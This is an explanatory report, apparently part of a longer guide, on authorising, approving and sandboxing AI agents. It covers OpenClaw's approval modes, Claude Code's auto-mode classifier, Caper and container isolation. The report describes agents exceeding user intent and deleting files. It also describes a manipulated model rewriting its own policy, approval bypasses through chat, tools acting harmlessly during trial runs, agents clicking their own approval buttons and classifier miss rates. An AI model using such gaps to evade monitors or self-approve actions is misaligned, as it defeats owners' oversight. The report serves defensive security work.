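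Two existing internet standards provide much of what these checks need. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, from 2020, lets a program swap a broad credential for a narrower one that can name both the agent and the person it acts for. DPoP, from 2023, ties a credential to a secret key, so someone who steals only the credential cannot use it. However, DPoP's proof covers a request's web address and type but not its contents, which in a payment request would usually include the account number. The runtime therefore has to finalise the whole request before checking it and then send it unchanged, as SecureClaw does.

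Silverlock adds the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when the agent reads protected data. The runtime withholds the data until every enforcement point has applied the new limits, and only a new task can restore the permissions. This would solve Anna's earlier problem with the price list, because reading it would remove the permission to post. Silverlock presents a reference architecture without test results, and does not claim to solve the case of an agent serving several people with different rights.

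Even a narrow credential can't show what has already happened. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent that may buy one item gives two helper agents permission to buy one item each. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. The agent could similarly pay Anna's invoice twice if the bank's reply got lost and it tried again. To prevent this, the runtime must reserve the payment in a shared record before making it, and use the same identifier for every attempt. Withdrawing the agent's permission after a lost reply would stop a second payment but would not reveal whether the first had gone through.

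In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents and invited comments. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements.

### Command text and editable policies

OpenClaw can restrict the shell to a list of approved commands, which it recognises by their text. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large family of flaws to this method. The method assumes that a command's text reveals what the command will do, but a command can be rewritten in many ways without changing its effect, and the same text can do different things on different machines. Adding each newly discovered variant to the filter does not remove this assumption.

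Progent's rules have the same weakness when they govern a shell. A rule can compare a payment tool's account number with a known value because the number has its own field, but a shell command has no separate field for its target. A safer check would identify the file or service that the command is about to affect. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that determines the actual target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches only that target.

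A policy also fails as a boundary if the agent can rewrite it. A flaw in OpenClaw's gateway tool let a manipulated model change sensitive settings, including some that controlled the owner's own policies. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the flaw kept its high severity rating, even though the tool was owner-only, because OpenClaw's security model does not treat the model as trusted. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23.

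Designers sometimes build in the same weakness for convenience. AC4A has a mode named YOLO in which a language model grants the agent any permission it lacks. Sharma and Grossman say this provides no security beyond a log. Progent compares policies, which is a better compromise because the model may propose any change but cannot expand its own permissions without approval. That protection holds only if the agent has no other way to edit the policy, such as an unrestricted shell.

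### What strict checks cost

Published measurements suggest that policies strict enough to protect an agent make it moderately less useful. Shi and colleagues found that Progent left the share of completed tasks roughly unchanged on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, SecureClaw reduced that share from 70.1% to 60.8% when nobody was attacking, but raised it from 47.2% to 56.6% during attacks, since an agent that ignores a diversion is more likely to finish its work. Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL reduces the number of completed tasks, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent.

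FIDES shows that the design of the check affects how many tasks an agent completes as much as its strictness does. With the policy checks off, handling variables reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The basic agent reads every email directly, which makes everything it does afterwards untrusted, whereas FIDES can often keep the untrusted part out of the decision.

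Most of these figures come from OpenAI models released in 2024. Newer models resist more attacks unaided, so a check has fewer left to block. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, which is still a large proportional reduction.

Agents also complete more tasks when a refusal comes with an alternative. When SecureClaw blocks an action, it can suggest a permitted one, such as saving a draft and requesting approval. In a test on 50 ASB tasks, these suggestions raised the completion rate from 70% to 86% without letting any attack succeed. Zhou and Zhang propose avoiding the refusal by choosing a different plan. The agent should look for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set the user has granted. *Optimizing Agent Planning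 for Security and Autonomy* applies this idea to information-flow control, with a planner that takes the policy into account and so needs fewer approvals.

For Anna's invoices, such a plan is easy to find. The agent can look up Dan's account in her supplier records and take only the amount from the email. Nearly every invoice then goes through without a refusal, and if a supplier really does change banks, Anna has to make one phone call. The objection is therefore weak for payments, but it is much stronger for open-ended requests. Shi and colleagues attribute the success of Progent's first policies partly to AgentDojo's tasks, many of which state their goal clearly. "Pay Dan's invoice" is such a task, but if Anna says "sort out my paperwork", a policy that allows everything she might mean would also allow many things a thief might want.

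## Human approval and isolation from the host

Any policy loose enough for the agent to carry out "sort out my paperwork" will also allow some actions that Anna does not want. To limit the harm, a person or a second model can review an action before it runs, and Anna can run the agent where its mistakes do less damage.

### What an approval covers

OpenClaw can ask for approval before it runs a shell command on the host. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes five modes:

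| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| `deny` | OpenClaw blocks it |
| `allowlist` | It runs only if it is on a list |
| `ask` | If it is not on the list, a person decides |
| `auto` | If it is not on the list, a model allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person |
| `full` (default) | It runs without a prompt |

In `ask` mode, choosing "allow once" permits a single run. OpenClaw ties the approval to the exact command and its arguments, the folder it runs in, any environment variables set for it and the program file that the command's name refers to. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also records the script's contents and refuses to run the command if they change after the approval. If it can't identify the single file such a command will run, it refuses the command because the approval wouldn't fully cover what runs.

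This does for shell commands roughly what SecureClaw's fingerprint does for payments, but OpenClaw does not claim to track every additional file a script loads. The approval also does not fix which files the command acts on. If Anna approves the deletion of a folder and a new document is saved there before the command runs, the command deletes that document too.

Products differ in how much a lasting approval covers. OpenClaw's "always allow here" covers the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. Version 2026.8.1 added the folder limit and deactivated older approvals. Hermes saves a pattern and silently approves whatever matches it in later sessions. Nous Research includes `rm`, the program that deletes files, in its sample list of permanent approvals. An approval that broad covers files that did not exist when the owner gave it, which is the kind of remembered check that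 Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Hermes can also suggest new entries based on the owner's past approvals, but it never suggests recursive deletion, however often the owner has approved it.

### One command, two results

An approver usually sees the text of a command, which may not reveal its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a standard way to delete the results of an earlier build and rebuild a program. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what "clean" deletes. The approval prompt would look the same in a project where it removes only the build folder and in one where it removes the source code and its entire history.

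The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what it does. A model then approves or refuses the command based on a short report of its effects. If the model refuses, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file it should not touch. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

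| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model that had to guess a command's effects could be safe only by also refusing most harmless commands. But the trial run can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, and a malicious tool might detect the trial and act harmlessly until it ends. Wu and colleagues did not test against attackers who adapt in this way.

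The study used models as approvers, but a person can't see the contents of a Makefile either if the prompt doesn't show them. OpenClaw can attach a plain summary to some approval requests, such as the recipients of a message or the amount and payee of a payment. That would help Anna with Dan's invoice. It doesn't summarize which files a command will delete.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

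A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the vendor swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic classifier, a model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out the full breakdown:

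| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. A tester who reviewed everything it allowed would have caught only 6 of them, so review by people like the testers adds little.

Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after many of them, only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because they refused so few even early on, showing people fewer prompts would not be enough.

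Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the classifier as part of its product. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and Anna might well look harder at a command that would delete her own files. But she would have to be several times as attentive as the testers to match the classifier.

### Approval by a model

Auto mode is Claude Code's automated approval system. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. A fast filter checks most other actions and flags doubtful ones, which a slower step then reasons about. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

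The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to influence the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because hostile text usually arrives there. As a result, the classifier may be unable to determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up.

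In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history.

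*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the rate as 81% across 128 scenarios. The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, so its 89% figure is weak evidence about requests like "delete the old files", where whether deletion is safe depends on which files the user meant.

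OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Codex runs in a sandbox that has no network access by default, and Wu and colleagues note that the reviewer then receives only requests that reach outside the working folder. It would not review a mistaken deletion inside the folder.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 hidden-instruction attacks, with ten attempts at each:

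| Product and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, no approval | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without any approval step, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. For Codex, the rate of successful attacks fell by about two thirds, though the sandbox may account for part of the drop. The test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

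Hermes uses a model reviewer by default, but only for commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. OpenClaw uses one in its optional `auto` mode. *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw's announcement of the mode, lists what the reviewer received at the time: the command, its arguments, the folder, the names of environment variables and some technical analysis. The list does not include Anna's request, so such a reviewer can judge whether a command is risky, but not whether anybody asked for it. The announcement gives no error rates.

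### Approvals that travel through chat

An agent that takes instructions from a phone often needs approval while its owner is away from the computer. When Claude Code needs approval, it can show the prompt in the terminal and send it to a chat app at the same time, and it accepts whichever answer arrives first. A chat reply has to repeat a five-letter code, so a stray "yes" does nothing. Claude Code now relays text of up to 3,500 characters in full and shows only the beginning and end of anything longer. Versions before 2.1.211 cut the preview of a command to about 200 characters, so a person on a phone could approve a long command without seeing how it ended.

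Anyone who can reply through such a channel can approve, so Anthropic advises owners to add only people they trust with that power to the sender list. Anna would have to decide whether she trusts Ben with it.

In OpenClaw, people other than the command owner can sometimes approve commands. The advanced part of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* explains that Discord and Telegram use a list of approvers, which OpenClaw can take from the list of command owners. On Slack, Microsoft Teams and Matrix, people can by default approve a request in the chat where it began, under that chat's ordinary rules about who may send commands. If Ben can send commands there, he may be able to approve the command that his message caused. Clark and Wilson's separation of duty exists to prevent this. OpenClaw tells developers to treat the right to approve as equivalent to the right to run commands remotely.

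Two flaws from early 2026 allowed approvals from senders who were not authorized to give them. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes how a program that could send messages to the gateway, but had no right to approve commands, could approve one by sending the approval as a chat message. OpenClaw acted as a confused deputy because it carried out the approval through an internal connection that did have that right. GitLab's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) describes a flaw that let approvals typed as text on Discord bypass the list of approvers.

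An agent that controls the screen might click the approval button itself. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. These protections do not cover browser automation or other companies' tools, and OpenClaw advises owners not to combine `ask` mode with unrestricted screen control for a model they don't trust.

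### OpenClaw's default of running without prompts

OpenClaw does not prompt for approval by default, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The default assumes one trusted owner, so the person answering a prompt would usually be the person who sent the request. The project also argues that constant prompts are noisy for busy agents, and that owners should choose whether to turn them on. It adds that approvals were never meant to separate hostile users from one another.

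The weakness in this reasoning is that Anna's commands come from a model, and OpenClaw itself advises assuming that someone can manipulate the model. The project also describes running without prompts as useful where the environment is already trusted or sandboxed, but the sandbox is off by default too. A new owner who changes nothing therefore has neither approval prompts nor a sandbox.

Anthropic's tester study supports OpenClaw's choice not to make `ask` the default, because if people approve nearly everything, prompts would annoy owners and stop few dangerous commands. But the study also found that a model caught most of what people missed, so it does not support the current default over `auto`. OpenClaw has said that running without prompts is "too blunt" to be the only good answer for everyday use, and that it may make `auto` the default for more users. That would be an improvement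 for people who run the agent on the laptop that holds their files, although OpenClaw's reviewer needs the kind of testing that Anthropic's has had.

### Four kinds of separation

Isolation limits what a command can touch, even when nobody notices that the command is wrong. An owner can run the agent's commands in a container, under a separate account, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or on another computer.

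| Separation | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and programs outside it | Folders and credentials that the owner passes in; the operating system's kernel, which it shares with the host |
| Separate account | Files closed to that account | Files open to all accounts; the same kernel and network |
| Virtual machine | The host's files and kernel | Shared folders; the software that runs the virtual machine; the local network |
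| Separate computer | Everything stored only on the laptop | Files copied to it; the local network, if it is connected |

In all four, the agent can still use any online account it is signed in to.

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes its container as "not a perfect security boundary", and 39 of the 470 advisories in the Texas A&M study concerned it. The default settings are strict once an owner turns the container on. Commands have no network access and use a separate working folder instead of the owner's files. The owner can give the container read-only or write access to other folders, but OpenClaw blocks some common locations of passwords and keys. The gateway stays on the host, which keeps its credentials away from the agent's shell, but a flaw in the gateway still endangers the host. Unikraft's *Sandboxes* describes an alternative that puts the gateway and everything the agent runs in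 one small virtual machine.

Giving an agent the access it needs for useful work tends to weaken these limits. A skill that manages a calendar needs the calendar's password, and Hermes automatically passes the credentials a skill declares into the container. It mounts credential files read-only, so the agent can read them but not change them. Nous Research warns that code in the container can read the credentials an owner forwards and send them elsewhere.

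Hermes also skips its checks for dangerous commands when they run in a container, on the grounds that the container is the boundary. This is sound for commands that could damage only the container, but less sound once the container holds a password for Anna's online storage, because commands can then do damage outside it. The owner's blocking rules still apply in the container.

Claude Code has a lighter sandbox that uses operating system features. As Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described it in May 2026, commands could write only in the working folder but could read most of the computer, and they could connect only to approved internet domains. Anthropic stressed that the file and network limits depend on each other, because an agent with free network access could send out the keys it can read, and one with free access to files could tamper with the system to get network access. The sandbox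 covered shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or its control of the screen. If the sandbox failed to start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran the commands without it, unless the owner had chosen otherwise.

A separate computer offers less protection if the owner signs in to her personal accounts on it. For an agent shared by a company's staff, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with a dedicated operating-system account and browser profile. It tells companies not to sign the agent in to personal Apple or Google accounts or to a personal password manager. If Anna buys a second-hand computer for her agent and then logs in to her usual email on it, the files on her main computer are protected but her email is still exposed to the agent.

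### One mistaken deletion in four configurations

Suppose Anna worked for a client called Harbour last year and again this year. She tells the agent to delete the old Harbour files. It picks this year's files by mistake and deletes them from her Downloads and Documents folders and her online storage. She has no backups. In every configuration, she has given the agent the password and network access it needs to reach the online storage.

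1. OpenClaw runs on her laptop with its default settings.
2. OpenClaw runs on her laptop in `ask` mode, with no deletion commands on the list.
3. The agent's commands run in a container that can write to Downloads and can't see Documents.
4. The agent's commands run on a separate computer that has a copy of Downloads.

| Configuration | Downloads | Documents | Online storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Default** | lost | lost | lost |
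| **2. `ask` mode** | lost if she approves | lost if she approves | lost if she approves |
| **3. Container** | lost | safe | lost |
| **4. Separate computer** | only the copy lost | safe | lost |

In `ask` mode, preventing the mistake depends on Anna noticing it. The prompt would show a command that deletes a folder called Harbour, which is what she expects to see. Only the folder's contents or dates would reveal the mistake, and the prompt doesn't list them. If the agent deletes the online files through a separate storage tool rather than a shell command, this prompt doesn't appear for those files.

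The container protects Documents because the agent can't reach that folder, but it can't protect Downloads, which Anna opened so that the agent could delete things there. A separate account with the same access would give the same result, as long as other accounts can't access Documents. If she had left the container's network off, as OpenClaw does by default, commands inside it could not have reached the online storage, but the agent could not have done that part of the job properly either.

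The separate computer protects the originals only while changes to the copies are not copied back. Under OpenClaw's plain remote option, changes on the other machine do not return to the laptop automatically. Another option, mirror mode, copies the remote folder back after each command, so a deletion there could also delete the original. With a virtual machine, it also matters whether changes are copied back. Anna therefore has to either tidy the originals herself or let the agent's changes reach them and risk damage.

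None of the four saves the online files without help from Anna. Either a credential that could read the storage but not delete from it or a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have saved them in all four cases.

### The same limits for every requester

Suppose Ben sends the request instead of Anna. This time the agent picks the correct files, but Ben isn't allowed to delete them. The container behaves as before, because it receives a command and has no record of who asked for it.

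In the notation used earlier for shared agents, isolation reduces the agent's permissions from P(a) to P(a) ∩ S, where S is everything the sandbox permits. Neither P(a) nor S depends on the person asking, so the agent has the same permissions whether Anna or Ben asks. An authorisation check would also need the requester's permissions, P(u).

By default, OpenClaw creates one container per agent, so Anna and Ben share a container if both their conversations run in the sandbox. Ben can then ask for a file that the agent saved there while working for Anna. The owner can choose one container per conversation instead, which separates their files as long as Anna's and Ben's messages go to separate conversations.

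Isolation can replace authorisation if each person gets a separate environment. For example, Anna could give Carla an agent limited to the project schedule. But the software that routes messages would have to identify every sender correctly, and anything the environments share, such as a folder or an email account, would need its own check on what each person may do.
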